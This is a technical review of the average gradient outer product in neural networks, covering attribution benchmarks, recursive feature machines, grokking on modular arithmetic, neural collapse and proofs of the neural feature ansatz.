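Katakam tested the maps on images whose relevant pixels are known. The XAI-TRIS benchmark consists of 8 × 8 greyscale images, each containing a four-pixel shape that determines its class. In one task the shape brightens the pixels at a fixed place, in another it multiplies the random background there, and in a third it appears at a random position and angle. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark has realistic scenes of metal and rubber objects, and Katakam trained a ResNet-18 to tell which material was more common in each scene.

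The table gives the average overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and the truly relevant ones. Overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect map scores 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. This method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, here a black image, to the image being explained, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

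| Method | Fixed shape, brightened | Fixed shape, multiplied | Moving shape | Realistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| AGOP, local | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| AGOP, weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.129 |
| AGOP, global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.149 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 |

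The global variant performs clearly better when the shape multiplies the background. The slope at a relevant pixel then depends on the random background value there, so a single image is an unreliable measure of its relevance. For example, if the slope is 0.1 in one image, −2 in another and 1 in a third, the pixel looks almost irrelevant in the first image, but its mean squared slope over all three is 1.67. Pixels outside the shape have small slopes in most images, so their mean squared slopes stay low.

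Averaging has the opposite effect when the shape moves. If the shape is equally likely to cover any part of the image, each of the 64 pixels belongs to it in 4 out of 64 images. If a pixel's squared slope is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside it, every pixel has an average of 1/16. The map is therefore flat, and the global variant scores only 0.080, barely better than chance. The diagonal still describes the dataset correctly, since every position matters equally often, but it cannot show where the shape is in a given image. The weighted variant is almost the same as the local one here, because nearly equal weights hardly change the gradient map. Integrated Gradients follows the shape in each image and does much better than either.

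The portraits in the lipstick experiment are more like the fixed shapes, because eyes appear at roughly the same place in every picture. The diagonal worked on these portraits, but this is little evidence that it would work on photographs in which objects can appear anywhere.

A fourth XAI-TRIS task uses the exclusive-or rule, under which the effect of one part of the image depends on another. Every method covered the relevant area poorly. Katakam attributes this to gradients that cancel on average, but cancellation can't explain the failure of the global variant, which squares the gradients before averaging them. The global variant's highest-scoring pixel still lay inside the relevant area in 49.7% of images, compared with 4.8% for random scores.

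The results on realistic scenes are much weaker than the study's summary suggests. Katakam reports that the global and weighted variants beat Integrated Gradients by 37% and 18%, but Integrated Gradients did worse than random scores. The global variant was slightly better than random, the weighted variant was no better, and SmoothGrad beat both. The global variant's highest-scoring pixel never fell on a relevant object in the 500 test images. Masking did not help separate the methods, because deleting pixels in the global map's order had the same effect on the network's output as deleting them at random.

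*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a companion study on tabular data, replaces the diagonal with a reduced AGOP, rebuilt from the leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the full matrix. The method multiplies the gradient for one example by this reduced AGOP, then multiplies each entry by the difference between the corresponding input and its average. On three artificial tasks with 20 inputs, 14 or 15 of them noise, it gave the noise less credit than four standard methods did. On the simplest task, the noise inputs received 6.6% of the total score, compared with 16% under SHAP, the next best method.

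That advantage disappeared on real data. Katakam removed the highest-ranked inputs from a census dataset and a credit card dataset and retrained the network. The new method came last of five on the census data and third on the credit card data, though all five performed similarly. With most methods, removing the top 5 to 10% of the census inputs raised accuracy slightly, probably because other inputs carried the same information.

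### Saturated features

A slope can be small because an input doesn't matter, or because its effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient map assigns x no relevance, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) that a hidden unit can also carry information where its gradient is zero.

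Averaging over data helps if some examples lie on the sloping part. With half the data at x = 0.5 and half at x = 2, the AGOP of this function is 0.5. But if a function is flat below 0 and above 1, and the data are split equally between −1 and 2, the AGOP is zero even though x completely determines the output. Replacing x with its average, 0.5, would give every example an output of 0.5 and reveal the dependence.

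Classifiers often saturate when they convert their scores to probabilities, because a probability close to 1 hardly responds to small changes. Katakam avoids this by differentiating the scores before conversion, but the network itself can still have flat regions. Masking can reveal saturated inputs that the AGOP misses, while the AGOP uses only unaltered data, so each is a useful check on the other.

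### Steering a climate model

In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) test large changes to inputs while keeping the altered inputs realistic. They trained networks to predict sea temperatures in the eastern Pacific ten months ahead, using data from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical simulation of the tropical Pacific. To explain a forecast, they multiply the ocean's deviation from its average state by the square root of the AGOP. The resulting pattern emphasises directions that are both influential overall and present in that state.

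They then gave the network only the part of the deviation that lay along this pattern. For one extreme El Niño, this scored 83% in the convolutional network, which means that it moved the forecast away from the average-state forecast by either 83% or 117% as much as the full deviation did. The plain gradient scored only 20%, although by definition it is the direction in which tiny changes have the largest effect. In a fully connected network, the pattern and the gradient scored almost the same, at 90% and 87%.

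Hui and colleagues also changed the simulated ocean. They started from ten ordinary states and nudged each one along the El Niño pattern over three months, avoiding unusual combinations of currents and temperatures. They then ran the simulation for ten months. Nine of the ten runs ended between 4.33 and 4.59 °C above normal, close to the 4.45 °C of the original event, and the tenth reached 3.16 °C.

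The same procedure with a La Niña pattern produced cooling in all nine runs for which suitable nudges were found. Patterns from the plain gradient and from a simple average of the states before strong events also pushed every completed run in the intended direction. The AGOP pattern produced the most warming on average, but for cooling it did about as well as these two alternatives.

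## Recursive feature machines, which learn features from the AGOP alone

If the AGOP is enough to explain how networks learn features, adding it to a model that cannot learn features should give that model the same ability. The recursive feature machine (RFM) of Radhakrishnan and colleagues adds the AGOP to kernel regression, whose similarity function is otherwise fixed. An RFM has no layers of weights and does not use gradient descent, so any features it learns that ordinary kernel regression misses come from the AGOP.

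### The algorithm

The RFM uses a Laplace kernel in which a matrix M redefines the distance between two inputs:

k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖_M), where ‖x − z‖_M² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).

If M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary distance. If M is diagonal, each input's squared difference is multiplied by that input's diagonal entry, and an input whose entry is 0 has no effect on distance. Off-diagonal entries allow M to stretch or shrink combinations of inputs in the same way. The algorithm has four steps:

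1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Fit kernel regression to the training data, using the distance that M defines.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function over the training data.
4. Replace M with this AGOP and return to step 2.

Ten rounds or fewer are usually enough, and users can keep the model from the round that predicts best on held-out data. Many versions replace M with a power of the AGOP, often its square root. Some also add a small constant to the diagonal of the table of similarities, so that the model doesn't have to fit every label exactly.

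A small example with four training points, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), shows what one round does. The label is the first input, so the second input is irrelevant. With γ = 1/2 and M equal to the identity, the exact fit gives each point with label 1 a weight of 1.32 and each with label −1 a weight of −1.32. The Laplace kernel has a kink where x equals a training point, so the slopes below leave out each point's own term.

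At (1, 1), the fitted function has a slope of 0.357 along the first input and −0.129 along the second. The second slope isn't zero, because the predictions sag towards zero as one moves away from the training data. The other three points have slopes of the same sizes, and the signs are such that the off-diagonal products cancel. The AGOP is therefore

G = diag(0.127, 0.017).

Before this round, (1, 1) was as far from (1, −1), which has the same label, as from (−1, 1), which has the opposite label. With G in place of M, the first distance is 0.26 and the second 0.71. Further rounds widen the gap:

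| Rounds completed | Distance between points that differ only in the relevant input | Distance between points that differ only in the irrelevant input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.6 |

The ratio matters more than the distances themselves, since shrinking every distance equally has the same effect as lowering γ. The loop works here because the first fit responds more to the relevant input than to the irrelevant one. If it had the larger slope along the irrelevant input, the next round would give that input more influence. A later section covers recovery theorems, which state conditions under which the loop finds the right directions.

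### Agreement with networks

On 12 CelebA tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the RFM's final M with the first-layer NFM of a fully connected network trained on the same images. The top eigenvectors of the two matrices had a correlation above 0.99 on every task. Each is only one direction out of 27,648, but on these tasks it shows the recognisable pattern, such as the outline of a pair of glasses. The features also matched closely on SVHN images of house numbers and on artificial tasks in which a polynomial depends on a few directions.

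The RFM's matrix comes from a separate model that does not use the network's weights, so no part of this agreement is automatic, whereas the correlations within a single network are partly so.

M reweights only the original inputs, so an RFM has nothing that corresponds to the features in a network's deeper layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point this out, and note that RFMs still matched or beat deep networks on tabular data.

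### Tabular data, then and now

Their main benchmark was the 121 tabular classification tasks on which they had also tested the ansatz. Earlier researchers had compared 179 methods on these tasks and found that the best was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% | 17.79 |
| Laplace kernel without feature learning | 83.76% | 28.48 |
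| Random forest | 81.96% | 33.52 |
| Neural network | 79.37% | 44.13 |

The RFM took 40 minutes on two graphics cards, and the neural networks took five hours. The Laplace kernel alone was already 4.4 points more accurate than the networks, and the AGOP added only 1.6 points. Most of the RFM's lead in accuracy on this benchmark therefore comes from the kernel rather than from feature learning. The AGOP helped more on the larger datasets.

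These results are now mainly of historical interest. The current version of the method, xRFM (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), was designed to fix several weaknesses of the original, including its use of a single matrix to describe the whole dataset. Suppose a function depends on three inputs when x₀ is positive and on three different ones otherwise. The original RFM marks all seven inputs, including x₀, as relevant everywhere. xRFM first splits the data in half along the top eigenvector of an AGOP, repeats this until no group is too large, and fits a separate RFM to each group. In this example, it splits on x₀ and then finds the right three inputs on each side.

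xRFM also chooses among more kernels and can use only the diagonal of the AGOP. This suits tables, whose columns usually have separate meanings. On 100 regression datasets from a benchmark called TALENT, it was the most accurate of the methods compared, ahead of 31 others, and it was third on 200 classification datasets. It was also significantly more accurate than the original RFM and than kernel regression without feature learning.

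xRFM's standing has since fallen. TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, rates methods by Elo, a score based on how often each method beats the others, with an untuned random forest set at 1,000. In the leaderboard that *TabAbax* (2026) reports, the best version of xRFM has an Elo of 1,336, almost exactly the same as that of tuned XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. That version of xRFM ranks 32nd of 99 entries on regression and 49th on classification. With default settings, xRFM's overall Elo is 1,036.

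The leaders are foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) puts the top one, LimiX-2-1016, at about 2,000. Methods that learn each table from scratch all trail them. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that even the best tuned networks and tree ensembles are more than 300 points behind every size of the Kumo Tabular model. Networks trained from scratch are a more relevant comparison for the AGOP, and here the early result has reversed. RealMLP, a carefully tuned fully connected network, scores 1,670 on regression and 1,464 on classification, against 1,495 and 1,322 for xRFM.

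RFMs remain useful when researchers want to see which inputs a model relies on. In *Interpretable QSPR Modeling using Recursive Feature Machines and Multi-scale Fingerprints*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used them to predict the solubility of molecules on nine datasets. They reported better accuracy than graph neural networks and used M to score the chemical fragments that affect solubility.

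### Grokking with a star

Grokking is a sharp rise in test accuracy long after a model has fitted its training data. It is a more specific sign of how a model learns than a benchmark score, which mainly measures how well the model predicts.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues produced it with 553 photographs, 500 of planes and 53 of trucks. Each had a small star in the corner, like the images in the previous section, but here the star was white for one class and black for the other. A fully connected network soon classified nearly all the training images correctly, but only about 80% of the test images. As training continued, its feature matrices became concentrated on the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

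The RFM fitted every training image in every round. In the first round, when M was the identity and the model was plain kernel regression, it classified 55.8% of the test images correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Test accuracy rose to 100% in later rounds as M came to highlight the star. Only M changed between rounds, so the reweighting accounts for the whole increase.

This feature is easy to find because the star is always in the same place and predicts the class perfectly. In modular arithmetic, no single part of the input predicts the answer perfectly.

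### Grokking modular arithmetic

In arithmetic modulo 61, numbers wrap around after 60, so 40 + 30 = 9. Mallinar and colleagues trained RFMs on examples of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in this system. They encoded each number as a list of 61 entries, all zero except a single 1 in the position of that number. An input is two such lists joined, and the model has to predict the list for the answer.

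This encoding gives no information about the arithmetic, because every number is equally far from every other. When the task is addition, the training pairs most similar to an unseen pair are those that share one of its numbers, and all of these have a different answer from the unseen pair. Ordinary similarity therefore favors wrong answers, and the RFM's test accuracy starts near zero.

With a kernel based on squared inner products, test accuracy did not improve for about eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. The training error was zero throughout, so it could not be used to predict the jump. Even the model's error on the correct answer alone stayed flat during the early rounds. Gradient descent cannot have caused this pattern, because the RFM does not use it. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that grokking can come entirely from feature learning.

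M is a 122 × 122 matrix made up of four 61 × 61 blocks. The two blocks linking the first number to the second become circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. The entry linking a first number a to a second number b then depends only on a − b modulo 61, or on a + b modulo 61 in a mirrored version. The AGOP can evidently recover this kind of structure as well as the few relevant directions in the multi-index models of the first section.

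For multiplication and division, M looked disordered until Mallinar and colleagues reordered its rows and columns, which revealed the same stripes. They ordered the numbers from 1 to 60 by exponent, since each is a power of 2 modulo 61 and multiplying two powers of 2 adds their exponents.

To track this structure, they measured how far the blocks were from being circulant and the cosine score between the current M and the final one. Both measures improved steadily while test accuracy was still near zero, so the sudden jump in accuracy follows gradual changes in the features. Neither measure could have been used to predict the jump, because the first requires knowing the right structure and the second requires the finished matrix.

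The circulant pattern is evidently enough for a standard kernel machine to solve addition and multiplication, whatever the particular values in the blocks. The researchers filled the blocks with random numbers arranged in this pattern and transformed the inputs with the resulting matrix. The kernel machine then solved both tasks better than the RFM, without any feature learning.

The same pattern appeared in neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on half of all possible pairs, and these also grokked. Their NFMs had circulant blocks, and the correlation between the NFM and the square root of the AGOP ranged from 0.924 (multiplication) to 0.955 (addition). Random circulant features also helped. With only 17.5% of the pairs for training, networks given these features reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, whereas networks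 given the ordinary encoding had not reached it after 3,000 passes. Penalising the trace of the AGOP during training also led to grokking.

Earlier studies found that networks solve these tasks with a Fourier method. The method represents each number as a set of waves whose phases encode the number, multiplies the waves so that the phases add, and reads the answer from the result. Mallinar and colleagues prove that kernel machines with certain circulant matrices implement this method exactly. The proof assumes that the model is trained on every possible pair and has a separate matrix for each possible answer. In practice, an RFM is trained on only some of the pairs and has a single matrix, so the theorem makes it plausible, but does not prove, that RFMs use the Fourier method.

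### Symmetric training data

The choice of training pairs can stop an RFM from generalising at all. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained RFMs on addition modulo 61 using every pair except pairs of equal numbers, such as (5, 5). This left 3,660 of the 3,721 pairs for training, far more than the random half that is normally enough. The RFM got none of the 61 held-out pairs right.

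The training set in this experiment is symmetric, because for every pair (a, b) it also contains (b, a). When Tomàs and colleagues broke the symmetry by moving one random pair from the training set to the test set, test accuracy with a Gaussian kernel rose from 0% to 98%. Moving any number of pairs together with their mirror images had no effect. Accuracy with the quadratic kernel rose more slowly, reaching 91% after they had moved 200 random pairs.

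The failure occurs because each block of the learned matrix has a single stripe instead of the full circulant structure. The stripe encodes the rule that swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged. This rule is correct and is enough to relate every training pair to another one, but it doesn't help with (5, 5) because swapping its numbers gives the same pair.

Tomàs and colleagues then tested this explanation on addition modulo 29. They started a new RFM from the single-stripe matrix and trained it on a random half of the pairs. They predicted that it would get a test pair right only if the pair's mirror image was in the training set, and the prediction was correct for every test pair.

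An RFM that started from the matrix for a different symmetry got all the held-out pairs right, so symmetric data do not always cause failure. The experiments cover only kernel machines. Testing neural networks on the same splits would be useful, because a shared failure would be better evidence that the two kinds of model learn similarly than a shared success, which could just mean that both are good at the task.

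### Noisy and repeated data

RFMs lose more accuracy than neural networks when some training labels are wrong. *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis by Gil Pasternak at UC San Diego, repeats the modular arithmetic experiments with some of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. Networks kept a test accuracy above 80% with up to 32% of the labels wrong. The RFM's accuracy fell steeply, and at the highest noise level it was 68 percentage points lower than the networks'.

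The weakness could be in the kernel regression or in the features. To find out, Pasternak fitted a Laplace kernel to the first-layer activations of a network trained with 16% wrong labels. This combination was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level, and more accurate than the network. Kernel regression can therefore be accurate despite the noise if it has good features.

This experiment alone does not show that the AGOP is the problem, though, because a network's activations are nonlinear functions of the input, whereas M can only reweight the inputs linearly. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it used random circulant features, which are also a linear reweighting. With these features, kernel regression was much more accurate than the RFM under noise, so a suitable M exists and the RFM fails to find it.

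The RFM's accuracy also fell when the training pairs were drawn at random with replacement, so that some occurred several times and others not at all, but the network's hardly changed. The RFM did worse because it needs more distinct examples than the network does, not because of imbalance, as Pasternak first thought. In follow-up runs, accuracy rose almost in proportion to the number of distinct pairs, and repeated pairs made no difference.

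The thesis proposes a modified RFM that transforms the labels with a power of the table of similarities, usually the inverse, before fitting. The modified RFM also averages the AGOP over several rounds and fits the labels less tightly. These changes close an average of 64% of the gap under label noise. Because the modified RFM still learns its features from the AGOP, much of the original shortfall must come from the function whose slopes the AGOP averages, rather than the AGOP itself. The remaining gap is unexplained, and Pasternak did not test whether these findings hold outside mathematical tasks.

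### Deep RFMs and neural collapse

An ordinary RFM has a single feature matrix, at the input. The 2023 work on convolutional networks introduced a version with many layers, the deep RFM. In the form that *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* studies, each layer performs these steps:

1. Fit kernel regression to the current representation of the data.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function and multiply the data by its square root.
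3. Apply random weights, which never change, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

The output becomes the input to the next layer. The resulting model has the same form as a neural network with random weights, except that an AGOP precedes each weight matrix.

The study uses deep RFMs to explain neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers. In the last layer, the representations of all training examples in a class converge to their average, and the class averages spread out until the angle between any two is the same. Most earlier explanations left out the training data and treated the last layer's representations as free variables.

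Deep RFMs trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits collapsed in the same way. After 18 layers, two images of the same class had almost identical representations once the overall average was subtracted, with a cosine close to 1. For images of different classes, the cosine was close to −1/9, the value for ten directions spread as far apart as possible. Multiplying by the AGOP produced all of the convergence within classes, and the random weights and nonlinearity partly reversed it.

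A linear model shows why. Suppose f(x) = βᵀx reproduces the training labels exactly, where each label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Jacobian is βᵀ at every point, so the AGOP is ββᵀ. Multiplying a training example by it gives

ββᵀx = βy,

which depends only on the label. All the examples of a class land on the same point in a single step. The square root of the AGOP, which the deep RFM uses, has the same effect. For kernels that are close to linear, the study proves that each layer reduces the distance from full collapse by a constant factor, up to a small error. This proof requires at least as many dimensions as training examples.

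The step from deep RFMs to ordinary networks is less certain. The researchers split each weight matrix W into two parts, one that rotates and stretches the layer's input and one that only rotates the result. The NFM captures the first part. In fully connected and convolutional networks with small starting weights, this part accounted for most of the convergence within classes, and the nonlinearity for little. A final rotation cannot change the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so the experiment compares the weights as a whole with the nonlinearity, and it shows that the weights produce most of the convergence.

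Attributing that effect to the AGOP requires the ansatz, but the average correlation between the NFM and the AGOP was only about 0.74 for both the fully connected network on MNIST and the ResNet on CIFAR-10. The theorem for deep RFMs predicts both convergence within classes and even spacing between them. In these networks, the convergence also appeared strongly in earlier layers, but the even spacing appeared strongly only in the last layer.

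### Two routes to the same matrix

An RFM and a network could learn the same features in different ways. If models fit a target well, their AGOPs all approximate the same EGOP, however the models learned. Even a crude method that tried deleting each pixel in turn, and kept only the deletions that reduced the error, would end up with the star. Any two successful learners should therefore be expected to agree on faces and stars, as the RFM and the network do.

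Modular arithmetic is better evidence, because the task does not determine the AGOP. A model has to be right only on inputs made of zeros and ones, and infinitely many functions with different gradients can do this. RFMs and networks still both learned circulant blocks. But the task has the same symmetry as these blocks, since adding a number to one input and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged. Other learning methods that treat all numbers alike might therefore learn this structure too.

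The two models also use slopes at different times. A network changes its features and its predictions together, so its early features depend on the slopes of a partly trained model. Radhakrishnan and colleagues regard this as an inefficiency that RFMs avoid. When some labels are wrong, it may be an advantage, because the network can learn the general pattern before it memorises the errors. The RFM has already fitted nearly every wrong label by the time it first computes an AGOP.

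A more direct test would be to train a network while preventing its weights from aligning with the AGOP, and see whether it still learned the relevant features. If it did, the AGOP mechanism would be sufficient for learning features but not necessary.

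## Proofs that trained weights align with the AGOP

The AGOP is G = WᵀKW, where K is the AGOP with respect to the hidden units' preactivations, and the NFM is WᵀW. To prove the ansatz, one therefore has to show that K drops out or changes only the power of G. Researchers have proved this for several simplified networks. The reason it holds differs between networks, and some of the reasons have little to do with learning.

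### One training example

Write the network as f(z) = g(Bz), where B is the first layer's weight matrix and g is everything after it. Suppose there is only one training example, an input x with label y, and gradient descent adjusts B alone to reduce ½(y − f(x))². With learning rate η, each step is

B ← B + η (y − f(x)) ∇g(Bx) xᵀ.

Here y − f(x) is a number and ∇g(Bx) is a column with one entry per hidden unit, so every step changes each unit's weights by some multiple of x. If B starts at zero, it always has the form axᵀ, where the column a changes during training. The NFM is then

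BᵀB = ‖a‖² xxᵀ.

The gradient of f at any point z is Bᵀ∇g(Bz), which is x times the number a · ∇g(Bz). Its outer product with itself is

∇f(z)∇f(z)ᵀ = (a · ∇g(Bz))² xxᵀ.

Both matrices are scalar multiples of xxᵀ, and averaging over many points z changes only the scalar. This is the simplest case that Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove in their preprint. The table lists it with three related results, all for networks with one output and a first layer that starts at zero.

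| Network | Layers that train | Training examples | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any depth and activation | First | One | Any number |
| Any depth and activation | First | Any number | One |
| Two linear layers, infinitely wide | First | Any number | Any number |
| Two linear layers, infinitely wide | Both | Any number | Two |

With many examples and a single step, the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, replaces x. The proof assumes that g is zero at zero but has a non-zero slope there, since otherwise B would never change. Beaglehole and colleagues (2023) prove a convolutional version, in which the direction is the sum of all patches, each weighted by the label of its image.

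In every row of the table, the first layer has the form W = arᵀ for some direction r. All the hidden units then read the same combination of inputs, and

WᵀKW = (aᵀKa) rrᵀ.

The factor aᵀKa is a number, so K doesn't affect the score, whatever the later layers do. The result also holds for any power s, because each matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue. Replacing K with a random matrix would leave the score at 1, whereas in the ring task it lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.53. These results establish that gradient descent from zero begins by building a layer whose output depends on only one direction of its input.

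The argument fails at the second step when there are many examples and g is nonlinear, because the gradients ∇g(Bxᵢ) differ between examples. The updates then no longer share a single column, and B gains further directions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to a general proof.

### An identity that needs no training

Their Theorem 1 covers first layers that read many directions. It concerns ReLU networks of any depth and makes these assumptions:

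- The weights above the first layer are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The layers above the first hidden layer are infinitely wide.
- The inputs are independent standard normal variables.
- When computing gradients, one may replace each weight matrix with a fresh random copy. The preprint calls this the gradient independence ansatz and cites a proof of it for ReLU networks.

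The theorem holds for any first-layer weights W₁: the gradient outer product, averaged over the inputs and the random last-layer weights, equals W₁ᵀW₁/k₁, where k₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer.

The proof works by showing that K is proportional to the identity matrix. An off-diagonal entry of K is the average product of the output's slopes with respect to two different hidden units. These products average to zero because the weights above these units are random with mean zero. A diagonal entry is the mean squared slope for one unit, and it differs between units only if some are off more often than others, since the slope is zero while a ReLU unit is off. Normal inputs are as likely to be x as −x, so every unit is off exactly half the time and the diagonal entries are all equal.

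The proof works for any input distribution with this symmetry, but may fail for one without it. Suppose the inputs are always positive, and one hidden unit has weight 1 on the first input only, while another has weight −1 on the second input only. The NFM is the identity matrix. But the second unit is always off, so G is proportional to diag(1, 0), and no power of G matches the NFM. This matters for deeper layers, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose to apply the theorem repeatedly, by training and fixing the first layer and then treating the second layer as the first layer of a smaller network. The second layer's inputs are the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative.

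A more basic limitation is that the theorem does not involve labels, training error or gradient descent. If one put random layers on top of the first layer of a network trained to detect glasses, the theorem would give a perfect match between the first layer's weights and the AGOP, although the new network's output would have nothing to do with glasses. It would also give a perfect match for a first layer of random numbers. Because the theorem holds equally well for trained and untrained weights, it cannot explain how training changes them.

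The preprint interprets the one-example case to mean that feature learning is greatest when the ansatz holds exactly. The theorem also complicates this interpretation, because in the theorem's setting the ansatz holds exactly even though the network may have learned nothing.

In a trained network, the upper layers have adapted to the first layer, so there is no reason to expect K to resemble the identity. In the ring task, Beaglehole and colleagues' *Feature learning as alignment* found that the standard deviation of K's eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean. It would be zero if K were a multiple of the identity, so the match of 0.93 in that network must have some other cause.

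### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function in between:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x.

A deep linear network can represent only linear functions, but its layers still interact during training. Its Jacobian at every input is the product of the weight matrices, so the AGOP is G = (W_L ⋯ W₁)ᵀ(W_L ⋯ W₁).

Two adjacent layers are balanced if W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, and likewise for each later pair. This means that the second layer amplifies each hidden direction exactly as much as the first layer supplies it. Gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves balance. To see this for two layers, let R be the derivative of the training error with respect to the product W₂W₁. The layers then change at the rates

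dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀR and dW₂/dt = −RW₁ᵀ.

Both W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ therefore change at the rate −(W₂ᵀRW₁ᵀ + W₁RᵀW₂), so their difference stays constant. If it starts at zero, it remains zero.

Balance makes it possible to remove the upper layers from G one at a time. With two layers,

G = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

With three layers, replacing W₃ᵀW₃ with W₂W₂ᵀ gives W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)²W₁, which equals (W₁ᵀW₁)³. With L layers, G = (W₁ᵀW₁)^L, so the NFM equals G^(1/L) throughout training. In this case K matters and is not close to the identity. It has the same eigenvectors as W₁W₁ᵀ because every layer amplifies the same directions.

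Edward Tansley, Estelle Massart and Coralia Cartis give this proof in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) had already treated networks of any depth that reconstruct a matrix from linear measurements, although Tansley, Massart and Cartis describe the earlier result as limited to two layers. The power in the 2024 paper is 1/(L − ℓ + 1) for layer ℓ, which is 1/L at the first layer and 1 at the last.

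The three two-layer networks below show why the power depends on how the scaling is split between the layers. They all compute the same function, which multiplies the first input by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so they all have the AGOP diag(16, 1).

| W₁ | W₂ | NFM | Relation to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 1) | diag(4, 1) | NFM = G to the power 1/2 |
| diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | diag(16, 1) | NFM = G |
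| diag(1, 1) | diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | No positive power fits |

Only the first network is balanced, and its power is 1/2, as the theorem predicts for L = 2. In the second network, all the amplification happens in the first layer, and the upper layer scales every hidden direction equally. The same is true in Theorem 1, which gives s = 1 at any depth. The proofs therefore support different values of s depending on how amplification is distributed across the layers. Mallinar and colleagues use s = 1/2 for networks with one hidden layer, which agrees with the linear theory even though their networks have quadratic activations.

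Balance is a much stronger condition if the network has only one output. W_L is a single row, so W_LᵀW_L has rank one. Balance then forces every other weight matrix to have rank one too, and the first layer again depends on a single input direction. The power 1/L is therefore informative only for networks with several outputs.

### Restoring balance with weight decay

Ordinary random starting weights are not balanced, and gradient flow preserves the imbalance. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at a rate λ, removes it. It adds −2λW₁W₁ᵀ to the rate of change of W₁W₁ᵀ, and −2λW₂ᵀW₂ to that of W₂ᵀW₂. The contributions from the training error still cancel in the difference between the two matrices, so this difference shrinks by the factor e^(−2λt) after time t, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. Tansley and colleagues use this to prove that the gap between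 G and (W₁ᵀW₁)^L also shrinks to zero. Their bound on the gap between the NFM and G^(1/L) shrinks more slowly, as e^(−2λt/L), especially in deeper networks.

Weight decay shrinks both the NFM and the imbalance. In directions that the training error does not maintain, they shrink at the same rate, so the imbalance does not get smaller relative to the NFM. It does so only in the directions that the network needs for its predictions.

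Tansley and colleagues tested the theory on networks with several linear layers followed by one ReLU layer, using a target function that depended on 5 directions among 20 inputs. They compared the NFM with powers of the linear part's AGOP. From a balanced start, the cosine score was highest at the power 1/L, even though they trained with stochastic gradient descent. From PyTorch's default starting weights, the score was highest at 1/L only with enough weight decay. In one network with five linear layers, the score at the power 1/5 rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after.

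Restoring the balance can be slow. Their networks trained for 60,000 passes through 2,048 examples, in batches of 64 and with a learning rate of 0.0001, or 192 units of time. By the formula, about 2% of the original imbalance should remain after that time when λ = 0.01. Deeper networks took longer to align, consistent with the bound, and momentum sped up alignment.

### Obstacles in practical networks

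The conservation law behind these proofs is exact only for infinitely small steps. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) notes that each finite step of gradient descent can add an imbalance proportional to the square of the step size, and that the law generally fails for optimisers that measure the size of a step in a non-Euclidean way.

Polar updates are one such optimiser. They replace each gradient matrix with one that moves the weights equally far in all of its directions. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports that, in long runs with polar updates on ReLU networks, the relevant subspace contained 83% to 90% of the AGOP's total eigenvalue but only 29% to 50% of the squared weights. These shares would be equal if the NFM were proportional to G. A power of G below 1 might still fit, because it evens out the eigenvalues, but the study did not test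 one.

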